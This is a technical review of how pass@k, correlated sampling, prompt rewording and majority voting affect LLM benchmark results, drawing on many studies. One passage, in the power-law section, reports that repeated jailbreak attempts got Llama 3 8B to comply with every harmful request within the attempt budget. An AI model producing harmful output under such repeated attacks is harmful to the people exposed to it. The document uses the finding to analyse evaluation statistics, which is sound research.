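Chen and colleagues' estimator of pass@k for an item with c correct answers among n samples is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) prove in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that it is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. If the model succeeds on an item with probability p, all k samples in a given group fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of groups of k samples in the log that failed completely, so its average over many logs is also (1 − p)^k.

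Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving an item on each attempt and tries it ten times. The true pass@10 is 65%, but the average estimate is 49%. In 35% of logs the model never succeeds, so the estimate is zero. Logs with more successes than expected don't offset these zeros, because no estimate can exceed 100%.

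### Why pass@k falls below the formula for independent samples

Bay and Yearick prove that pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the average accuracy over all items. If p is the accuracy on a single item, the probability that all k samples fail on it is (1 − p)^k. For two or more samples, this is a convex function of p, meaning its graph bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The average probability that all k samples fail is therefore at least (1 − s)^k, and equals it only when every item has the same p.

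For two samples, the shortfall has an exact size. The average of (1 − p)² is (1 − s)² plus the variance of p between items, and that variance is ρs(1 − s), where ρ is the correlation between two samples of the same item. So

pass@2 = s + (1 − ρ) × s(1 − s)

An independent second sample would add s(1 − s) to the success rate, and correlation removes a fraction ρ of that gain. At s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, a second sample raises the success rate from 20% to 28%, whereas an independent one would raise it to 36%. The formula also applies to two random wordings of an item if ρ is the cross-prompt correlation. Rewording the second attempt instead of reusing the same wording therefore adds (ρ_same − ρ_cross) × s(1 − s) to the success rate, which is 1.6 percentage points at s = 0.2 if the correlations are 0.5 and 0.4.

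### Diminishing returns from further samples

With more than two samples, pass@k depends on the whole distribution of p over the items. A common choice for this distribution is the beta, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Bay and Yearick give the conversions s = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). An average accuracy of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 therefore give α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, which puts most items near zero and a few near one.

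Under this model, if the first i samples of an item have all failed, the next one succeeds with probability

α / (α + β + i)

At α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, that is 20% for the first sample, 10% for the second, 2% for the tenth and 0.2% for the hundredth. Each failure makes it more likely that the item is one of the hard ones. Multiplying the chances of failure together gives the probability that all k samples fail, and one minus the result is pass@k:

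| Samples per item | Independent | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 64% | 46% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 66% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 97% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 86% |

After many failures, the chance that the next sample succeeds is about α/i. Adding up these chances between sample k and sample 2k gives about α × ln 2, whatever the value of k, so each doubling of the number of samples multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−α). This makes the failure rate a *power law*:

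probability that all k fail ≈ constant × k^(−α)

The constant is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, and equals 0.86 in the example. With independent samples at s = 0.2, about three more attempts halve the failure rate, whereas with correlated samples at α = 0.2, the total number of attempts must increase 32-fold. Reaching a pass@k of 99% would take 21 independent samples per item, compared with about 4.7 billion correlated ones.

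Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears when the distribution of the items' success probabilities p itself follows a power law near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. A beta distribution is therefore not required. Roughly, k samples solve the items with p well above 1/k and leave those well below it unsolved. As k grows, how fast the failure rate falls therefore comes to depend only on how many items lie in each range of very small p.

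One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail. Attackers tried repeatedly to *jailbreak* it, meaning to make it produce harmful output that it should refuse. Every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted the beta model to Brown and colleagues' published curves. The typical exponent was about 0.35, which means that halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many samples. A different model, in which all items are equally hard but successive attempts become less and less independent, fitted the curves about as well, so the shape of a pass@k curve is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Bay and Yearick's comparison of separate sessions does distinguish them,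 because it found almost no dependence between attempts beyond the difficulty of the problem.

The beta distribution is only an approximation. For Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics, Bay and Yearick measured an accuracy of 27% and a ρ of 0.48. A beta distribution with those values predicts that about 94% of problems have at least one correct answer among 10,000 samples, but in the logs 98% do.

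### Items the model never solves

If the model has no chance on some items, pass@k levels off below 100%. Bay and Yearick show that its limit is one minus the share of items with p = 0. In case B, that limit is 50%, and ten samples come close to it.

An item that has failed n times in a row could still have a success probability as high as about 3/n, because an item with that probability fails n times in a row about 5% of the time. After 10 failures, the probability could still be about 26% (3/n gives 30%, since the approximation is poor for small n). After 10,000 failures, it could still be about 0.03%.

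The limit is also specific to each prompt, so a search that varies the wording can have a higher limit, as in case A. Only items that fail under every wording used remain unsolved.

### Predicting pass@k from a few samples

Developers often want to know pass@k for a k larger than the number of samples they can draw per item. For example, a company with millions of users may care about a failure that appears once in 100,000 attempts. The unbiased estimator does not help here because it requires at least k samples of every item.

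*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains why any forecast beyond the number of samples depends on assumptions. With n samples per item, the results determine only n averages: those of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Pass@k for a larger k depends on higher powers too, and adding more items does not reveal them. The three benchmarks below give identical results when a model answers each item twice:

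| Distribution of success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the items at 40%, half at zero | 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Beta distribution with ρ = 0.25 | 20% | 32% | 64% | 90% |
| One item in five at 60%, the rest at 10% | 20% | 32% | 72% | nearly 100% |

A beta distribution fitted to two samples per item would give a predicted pass@100 of 90% for all three benchmarks. That would be 40 points too high for the benchmark with impossible items, because a beta distribution gives no item a success rate of exactly zero, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows.

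Several forecasting methods also make avoidable statistical errors. The most common method estimates pass@k for small k, fits a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic axes, and extends the line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with this method. The estimates come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent. They also differ in precision. With ten samples of an item that the model solves 5% of the time, the variance of the pass@10 estimate is about 50 times that of the pass@1 estimate. And the curve may become straight only at large k. At small k, the failure rate falls quickly as the search solves moderately hard items, and a line fitted there predicts that the rate will keep falling just as quickly. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

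Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed fitting the distribution of p instead, and predicting pass@k from it. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the error. But it first sorted the items into bins by observed success rate, and Kazdan and colleagues (a team that included Schaeffer) found this binning gave too much weight to very hard items. The method's forecasts for large k were consistently too low.

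Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each item. They always sample next from an item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. They do this because pass@k for large k depends almost entirely on the hardest items, so learning whether an easy item has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 is of little use. They tested the method on logs with 10,000 samples per item, covering programming contests, mathematics and harmful requests. Its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts came closest to the actual results across models and datasets. Choosing items this way helped on artificial data, but its effect was hard to isolate on the real logs.

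Tironi and colleagues extended the approach to mixtures of up to four beta distributions. They used data from 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 samples per item. From five samples per item, they predicted the average of pass@1 to pass@60 and the probability that all 60 samples are correct. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the shortcut that uses each item's observed success rate. On two collections of competition mathematics, with 30 to 53 problems per benchmark, the average errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 and 14.8 for the shortcut.

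The extra flexibility was seldom needed, because a standard criterion for choosing the number of distributions picked a single one in 95% of fits. On a benchmark of 30 problems, the 95% intervals for pass@60 were 25 points wide on average. More samples per item would not have removed all of this uncertainty, because part of it comes from using only 30 problems to represent others of the same kind. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator whenever there are at least k samples per item, and the fitted distribution only when there are fewer.

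These methods all assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, so they do not apply to a program that repairs its code after reading an error message, or to an attacker who learns from each refusal. They are also untested at the scale that matters most to large developers, since even 10,000 samples per item are too few to measure success probabilities much below 0.01%.

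### When every sample has to be right

A user who relies on a model for the same task every day may care more that all ten attempts succeed than that at least one does. Correlation makes it more likely that all of them succeed. The probability that all k samples of an item are correct is p^k, which is also a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its average across items is above s^k, the value under independence.

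If a model has 90% accuracy and we draw ten independent samples per item, all ten are correct on 35% of items. If per-item accuracy instead follows a beta distribution with ρ = 0.5, all ten are correct on 74%, because the errors are concentrated on fewer items. The same correlation lowers pass@10 only from almost 100% to 98.7%.

The unbiased estimate of the probability that all k samples are correct is C(c, k)/C(n, k). If 8 of 10 samples are correct, five samples chosen at random are all correct 22% of the time. The shortcut 0.8^5 gives 33%, which is too high for the same reason the shortcut for pass@k is too low. In the beta model, this probability also falls as a power law, with β as the exponent. This probability depends on how many items the language model almost always gets right, just as pass@k depends on how many it almost always gets wrong.

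### When new wordings beat repeats

On any single item, randomly chosen new wordings beat repeats if their average chance of success, m, is higher than that of the original wording, and it makes no difference how widely they vary. The variation matters across many items, because the original wording is lucky on some and unlucky on others, and repeating an unlucky wording costs a search more than repeating a lucky one gains. Let v be the variance of p between wordings of the same item, and let d be the amount by which the original wordings are better than the new ones on average. If v and d are small, changing the wording raises pass@k by about

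k × (1 − m)^(k − 2) × [(k − 1)v/2 − (1 − m)d]

The gain is zero if there is no variation and no difference in quality. It grows with v, and it is negative if the new wordings are worse and vary too little to compensate. For a single sample, the gain depends only on the difference in quality. The variation term grows with k, so the gain from new wordings can be negative with one sample but positive with ten.

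For example, suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly on half of the wordings of every item and a 10% chance on the other half, and the original wording is equally likely to come from either half. The last column assumes that 6% of the new wordings accidentally change the task, so no answer to them can be correct.

| Samples | Repeats of the original | New wordings | New wordings, 6% faulty |
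|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| 10 | 82% | 94% | 93% |

If every wording had the same 25% chance of success, at least one of five repeats would succeed 76% of the time, compared with 74% for five new wordings with the same fault rate. Rewording would then be worse at any number of samples because of the faults.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a more general result of this kind that covers any source of variety, including changes to the prompt. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit falls as the number of samples and the variation between prompts increase, and rises if some prompts are worse than the original. But the theorem assumes that the success rate varies by at least a minimum amount on every item that the model can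 solve. Only an experiment can establish whether a particular kind of rewording produces that much variation.

### Strategies, roles and rephrasings

Wang and colleagues ran such experiments, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In one, the model wrote 100 solutions to each of 399 short programming problems from the MBPP benchmark. They compared the plain prompt with three kinds of added text: a role, such as an innovator or a problem solver; a strategy for approaching the problem; and an irrelevant passage of nonsense verse.

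| Added to the prompt | pass@100 | Average text similarity of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.821 | 0.215 |
| Varied roles | 0.826 | 0.206 |
| Varied strategy instructions | 0.899 | 0.163 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.816 | 0.217 |

Adding strategy instructions to the plain prompt raised the number of problems solved by about 31. The number was about two higher with roles and about two lower with irrelevant text, differences small enough to be chance. Only the strategy instructions made the solutions noticeably less alike, which fits the theory that variety produced the gain. But good strategic advice could also have raised the success rate of each sample, and pass@100 alone does not separate the two effects.

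Another experiment helps separate the effect of variety from the effect of good advice. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, suggested ideas for solving each HumanEval problem, and GPT-4o mini received one idea with each attempt. Using the same idea for every attempt gave clearly lower success rates than using 50 or 100 different ideas. If the ideas had helped only as good advice, one idea should have done about as well as many, on average, at a single attempt, and using many should have given no advantage. The gain therefore came at least partly from variety.

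Raising the temperature gives some of the same benefit as varying the prompt. Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests at a temperature of 0.6. When they tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval, the plain prompt also improved, and the best result with strategy instructions was only 2.6% above the best result without them.

Wang and colleagues tested how closely the added text should relate to the question by comparing five kinds: baking tips, general study advice, ideas for solving the problem, a rephrasing of the question, and an exact copy of it. They drew 40 solutions per problem. Success rates were highest with solution ideas and lower with rephrasings, while baking tips and exact copies did not help. They conclude that additions work best when they are moderately related to the question. Irrelevant text can distract the model, and a near-copy barely changes what it does. But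 solution ideas also contain information that the question and its rephrasings lack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

In that comparison, the rephrasing came on top of the original question. Replacing the question with a rephrasing is a closer test of prompt variants, and it worked better than the comparison would suggest. With ten samples per problem on HumanEval, it raised pass@10 by these amounts relative to the plain prompt:

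| Model | Relative gain in pass@10 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.7% |

Each figure is for the best of three sources of rephrasings: the model itself, one other model, or a group of four. Choosing the best after seeing the results makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect. Translating the questions into Chinese and back gave GPT-4o mini a gain of 5.7%.

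Stronger models gained less. With 100 samples per problem on HumanEval, ideas from a group of models raised the success rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 90.9% to 96.3%. The 72-billion-parameter version rose only from 96.3% to 98.2%, a gain of three problems, and ideas from a single model did not help it at all. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves 96% of the problems has little room to improve. On harder programming problems from the APPS benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 still gained up to 7.4% in pass@100.

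### Rewriting the whole problem

Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) changed the questions more thoroughly in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*. In their method, Variator, a model writes several versions of a programming problem, each with a new background story, wording and variable names, and then writes one solution to each version. In one case, a problem about tiling a royal causeway became one about painting a spaceship. The input and output formats stay the same, so the original tests still work.

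Dalal and colleagues first checked whether success rates differ between versions. For each of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they chose one programming problem and one security challenge that the model solved sometimes but not always. Each task had up to 30 versions, with 50 attempts at each. In all four cases, the success rates varied far more than chance would explain. Human experts judged that about 6% of the rewritten programming problems were no longer equivalent to the original, so they left these out of the comparison.

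The differences between versions were large compared with the effect of giving the model help. On 25 versions of one programming problem, the average success rate was 60% without help, 68% with a one-sentence hint and 87% with a step-by-step guide. But the model did better on some versions without help than on others with the guide.

For the main experiment, they selected the 60 competition-level problems in APPS that had at least 60 test cases. Each model wrote 150 solutions to the original problem, and six solutions to each of 25 rewritten versions. This time nobody removed the faulty versions. They calculated pass@k from the average success rates:

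| Model and method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeats | 29.8% | 40.4% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Variator | 26.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini, repeats | 57.1% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| o3-mini, Variator | 55.3% | 70.9% | 74.5% | 76.6% |

Consistent with the theory, a single rewritten version did worse than the original, and Variator overtook repetition only with several samples. But its lead at k = 20 was less than one percentage point, or about half a problem out of 60. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the original problems in training, which would give the original wordings an unfair advantage.

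To remove that advantage, they replaced each original with whichever of its rewritten versions had the median success rate. The two methods then did about equally well with a single sample. At k = 20, Variator led by 5.4 points with Claude (48.2% against 42.7%) and by 2.0 points with o3-mini (76.6% against 74.6%).

Part of this larger advantage is probably a statistical artefact. The success rate for repetition now came from only 20 solutions per problem, while Variator's came from 480, with 20 for each of the other 24 versions. Putting an observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k, and the error is much larger with fewer solutions. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, its true pass@20 is 33%, but the formula gives 23% on average from 20 solutions. With 480 solutions, the average estimate is less than one point too low. Variator's scores hardly changed between the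 two experiments, so the gap grew because repetition scored lower. Some of that drop is real, since repetition also did worse at k = 1, where the formula is unbiased.

Dalal and colleagues also prove that rewriting can never do much worse than repetition and often does much better. Their model assumes that each version's success rate differs from the original's by a random amount of up to w in either direction, with values below zero counted as zero and values above one as one. Pass@k is then at least 1 − (1 − w/4)^k, even if the original's success rate is zero. At w = 0.2, ten versions would solve any problem at least 40% of the time.

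That guarantee depends heavily on the assumption, which implies that half of a problem's rewritten versions have a positive chance of success even when the original has none. Rewriting would then make every impossible problem solvable. This fits failures caused by unlucky wording, but a problem that requires knowledge the language model lacks would stay unsolved in every version.

Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier and mostly programming problems. Current models solve many of the same problems on the first attempt, so gains on these benchmarks would now be smaller. The theory suggests testing new wordings on problems that a current model solves only occasionally.

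### Variety without more correct answers

Making samples more varied does not by itself make any of them correct. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested methods that select ten varied chains of reasoning for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The selected chains differed more from each other than ordinary samples did, but no selection method had a higher pass@10 than ordinary sampling at the same level of variety. Selecting purely for variety cut the accuracy of individual chains from 68% to 50%, but pass@10 was still 91.5%, close to ordinary sampling's best result of 92.5%.

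Variety can help when samples would otherwise repeat the same failed approach. In *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Independent samples from these models often reached similar solutions. Changing the sampling process made the samples more varied and raised pass@k without further training.

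Training can have the opposite effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) compared a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a model's more successful answers more likely. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the trained model had a clearly lower pass@k than the original, even at fairly small k. On HumanEval, the trained model did better until k reached 16. The paper suggests that the loss of variety does less harm in programming, where many different solutions can be correct.

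*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 100 mathematics problems and found that 83.3% were duplicates after GRPO training, compared with 58.3% for ordinary sampling at a low temperature. Some of the added duplicates must be correct answers, because the trained model was more accurate on a single attempt. But its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. This is more direct evidence than the creative-task study that post-training can make samples redundant, though it comes from one small model and one training method.

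## Majority voting when the most common answer is wrong

Without a verifier, a correct sample helps only if its answer wins the vote. As the number of samples from one prompt grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. With enough samples, the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often to that item, almost always wins. Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of repeated voting therefore approaches the share of items whose modal answer is correct.

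Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to an item 40% of the time and the correct answer 35% of the time. The remaining 25% are various other wrong answers that rarely repeat.

| Samples | At least one is correct | The vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 43% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 28% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3% |

A majority vote over ten samples is more accurate than a single sample because rare answers seldom win the vote. Beyond ten, more samples reduce accuracy. The most common wrong answer leads the correct one by only five percentage points, so the correct answer often comes out ahead by chance in a small vote but almost never in a large one.

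Bay and Yearick call the share of items whose most common answer is correct a ceiling, but a small vote can beat it. If every item were like this one, the ceiling would be zero, yet a vote of ten would be right 43% of the time. The ceiling can also be much higher than the share of items that the model usually gets right, because a correct answer given only 35% of the time will eventually win every vote if it is the most common.

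### How large the gap is in practice

Bay and Yearick measured the limit of majority voting on MATH-500, using 256 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 1B. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 samples, which was still much better than the 27% or so for a single sample. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer was the most common but fell short of a majority, because the wrong answers were scattered.

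With 10,000 samples for each of GSM8K's school math problems, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer to nearly every problem, but majority voting levelled off at 87% accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter version produced at least one correct answer to 100% of the problems, and voting levelled off at 97%.

Those models are old, but Althoubi tested newer open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3, though with only eight samples per problem. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for models that reason at length before answering and by 3.5 points for models that do not. The reasoning models had less room to improve, and voting left about three quarters of the errors in place in both groups. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure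 is rough, because students collected the samples and did not log the exact model version.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making most items worse. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. The two models were again small and old:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
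| Accuracy with a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of being right | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The modal-answer limit explains this pattern. Voting pushes the chance of being right from p towards 100% if the correct answer is modal, and towards zero if it is not. When the correct answer is not modal, another answer is more common, so p is below 50% and the loss is less than 50 points. Gains can be larger. With four options, a modal answer has a share of at least 25%, so voting can add as much as 75 points. The average rises because a few large gains outweigh many small losses. Voting is therefore still the better choice for getting as many correct answers as possible, even though it hurts on most questions.

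### Agreement and confidence as warning signs

It would be better to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna calculated that using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would give 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score the result.

Bahuguna tested a rule that uses agreement among the first few samples and needs no answer key. It draws eight samples and accepts their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise takes a vote among 64. The rule needed 37% fewer samples than always using 64 for Qwen, and 29% fewer for Llama. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote, so the rule reduced sampling but did not avoid the harmful votes. On the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer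 was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

The model's own confidence did not help either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave its chosen option hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely one. By the time the model writes its answer letter, its reasoning has usually determined the choice, whether or not it is correct.

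Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain voting nearly always chose the same answer. In Qwen3 8B, one confidence signal, the probability of the answer, was higher for correct answers when reasoning was off but higher for wrong answers when it was on.

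### When a second wording changes the winner

New wordings can overcome the limit because they change how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a second wording of the item above raises the correct answer to 50% and lowers the same wrong answer to 25%. If half of the samples come from each wording, the correct answer gets 42.5% of the votes on average and the wrong one gets 32.5%. The pooled vote is right about 64% of the time with ten samples and 88% with a hundred, while a vote using only the first wording is right 43% of the time with ten and 28% with a hundred. A vote over ten samples from the second wording alone would be right 82% of the time, so pooling is mainly useful when you don't know which wording is better.

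For any set of equally used wordings, and any wrong answer a,

pooled lead over a = average over wordings of (share of the correct answer − share of a)

With enough samples, the correct answer wins the vote if its average lead across the wordings is positive against every wrong answer. If the same wrong answer is more common than the correct one under every wording, that average is negative for any mixture of those wordings, so no mixture can make the correct answer win. Suppose the first wording gives the correct answer 35% of the time and a wrong answer 40%, while the second gives them 44% and 45% of the time. Splitting the samples equally between the two wordings, instead of using only the first, raises the correct answer's share from 35% to 39.5%. Pass@k rises too, but the wrong answer still leads with 42.5%.

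Pooling can succeed even if the correct answer isn't the most common under any wording, as long as different wrong answers lead under different wordings. Suppose the correct answer has a 35% share under each of two wordings. One wrong answer has 40% under the first and 5% under the second, and another has the reverse. In the pool, each of these wrong answers has 22.5%, so the correct answer wins with 35%. The average sample is no more accurate, but the errors are split between wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so new wordings can correct the vote only by making the correct answer more common.

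By the same arithmetic, a correct answer that leads under the original wording can lose the pooled vote if the new wordings favour one wrong answer strongly enough.

Bay and Yearick propose testing whether settings that make answers less concentrated, such as a higher temperature or more varied prompts, also raise the voting limit. They have not run the test, but they predict that more varied answers will mean a higher limit. This need not hold, because a wording can also make answers more varied by moving probability from the correct answer to many scattered wrong ones. And if the whole answer is a single token, changing the temperature cannot change which answer is most probable, because it preserves the order of the tokens' probabilities.

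### Small gains from varied instructions

Hu and colleagues began their work on Dipper, which selects prompts for accuracy and semantic volume, with a test of seven fixed instructions. These asked the model to work step by step, for example, or to eliminate wrong options first. A small mathematics model, Qwen2-Math 1.5B, answered competition problems, and seven votes decided each answer:

| Seven votes from | Accuracy |
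|---|---|
| The plain prompt, repeated | 55.76% |
| One of the seven instructions, repeated (average) | 56.55% |
| All seven instructions, once each | 57.31% |

About half of the gain came from using better instructions than the plain prompt. Mixing the instructions added only about 0.8 percentage points, which is fewer than four of the 480 test problems.

The full method did better with two newer models:

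| Nine votes from | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, repeated | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| The nine most accurate of 200 prompts | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| Nine prompts chosen for accuracy and variety | 49.3% | 54.5% |

Choosing prompts for variety as well as accuracy added about 1.5 points for each model. The prompts' accuracies were measured on only 20 practice problems, so some of the "most accurate" prompts probably scored well by chance. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the model already did well. On a word-sorting task with Llama 3.1 8B, three Dipper prompts scored 38.8%, compared with 42.1% for three repeats of the same prompt, but nine Dipper prompts scored 50.0%, compared with 46.0% for nine repeats.

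Wang and colleagues, whose varied prompts had raised pass@k, found no consistent improvement with majority voting on competition mathematics. They point out that variety usually spreads probability over more answers. Any increase in the chance of the correct answer helps pass@k, but voting improves only if that answer becomes the most common. Voting can get worse if variety makes a correct modal answer less likely. Their results may differ from Dipper's because they used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, and did not select the prompts for accuracy.

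### Interpretations of a question

In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) compared varying the question with varying the model. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each yes-or-no question, and six GPT and Llama models, all now old, answered them. One vote combined a single model's answers to the three interpretations, and the other combined three models' answers to the same interpretation. For the GPT models, voting over interpretations scored 1.35 percentage points below the best of the three answers on average, while voting over models scored 3.73 points below. Rosales and Miret conclude that interpretations are the better source of variety.

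Their results give weaker support for interpreting the question at all. Voting over interpretations beat asking the original question in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4, voting lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 77.9% on one dataset and from 74.9% to 69.7% on another, but raised it from 68.5% to 81.8% on the third. They did not compare voting over interpretations with asking the original question three times.

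The Llama models seemed to gain the most, but their accuracy on some single interpretations was below 10%. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the scoring program probably could not find a yes or no in most of the answers. Some interpretations may also have changed the question. Rosales and Miret judged a third of the questions in a sample from one dataset to be ambiguous, and two readings of an ambiguous question can have different correct answers.

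### Different prompts for checking proofs

The clearest success for varied prompts is on a yes-or-no task, where errors cannot be spread across different wrong answers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether proofs of olympiad-level problems were correct, and compared the verdicts with human grades. The smaller models accepted too many flawed proofs. A model sometimes repeated the faulty step in its own reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap in the proof without treating the gap as an error.

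Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that counteract these habits. One such prompt is an instruction to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repairs. With twelve prompts combined, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The model's failures therefore depended heavily on the prompt, as in case A. But the prompts also led it to reject many correct proofs.

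A second search was for a set of prompts that would judge both kinds of proof well. The resulting set uses eight different prompts in twelve calls. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. The specialised prompts check, for example, whether the proof covers every case or meets the conditions of the theorems it uses. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favourable, so five rejections are enough to reject it. This threshold offsets the models' tendency to accept flawed proofs, which a simple majority would not do.

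On one dataset, the system raised the *balanced accuracy* of Qwen3.5 35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The model also became more consistent, with three runs on the same proof all giving the same verdict 92.0% of the time, up from 76.8%.

To test whether the variety mattered, Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt twelve times, then merged the prompts into one long prompt and ran it once. The mixed set was more accurate and consistent than either alternative for the two models tested. The merged prompt did about as well as an ordinary one, so listing all the checks together did not replace separate calls. The repeated prompt's voting threshold was chosen after the results were known, which favored it, so the eight-vote threshold alone does not explain the difference.

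The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of variety, because the search had also tuned the mixed set for accuracy, using GPT-OSS 120B and proofs from one of the three datasets. Overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the gains, since they carried over to other models and to the other two datasets.

Across these studies, a vote improved when the new prompts added more votes to the correct answer than to the most common wrong one. The proof-checking prompts did this by directing the model to errors it would otherwise miss, and Dipper did it to a lesser extent by selecting prompts for accuracy. Wang and colleagues' additions and the interpretations were not selected for accuracy, and their results were mixed. None of the successes came from paraphrases alone. A paraphrase gives the model no new way to check its answer, so it helps a vote only if the original wording was causing the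 wrong answer.

### Voting across models

Kohli found that the votes of nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. The study tested whether different models favour different wrong answers, which would split the errors in a vote. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged how one sentence relates to another, and in AlphaNLI they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

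To estimate how well voting would work if the models' errors were independent, Kohli measured how often each model confused each label with another. To account for item difficulty, Kohli measured these rates separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Kohli then simulated votes in which each model made errors at these rates, independently of the others.

| Test | Vote among nine models | Best single model | Independent voting |
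|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The votes fell about 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulations. Even when all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Some of the shortfall may come from item difficulty that the three levels of human disagreement do not capture. Ten levels explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI, compared with 6.8% for three. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent ones, so ambiguous items do not explain the whole gap.

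The best single model matched or beat the panel on two of the three tests and was within 0.2 points on the third. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because finding it requires labelled items. Adding a model to the panel could lower accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other models also helped.

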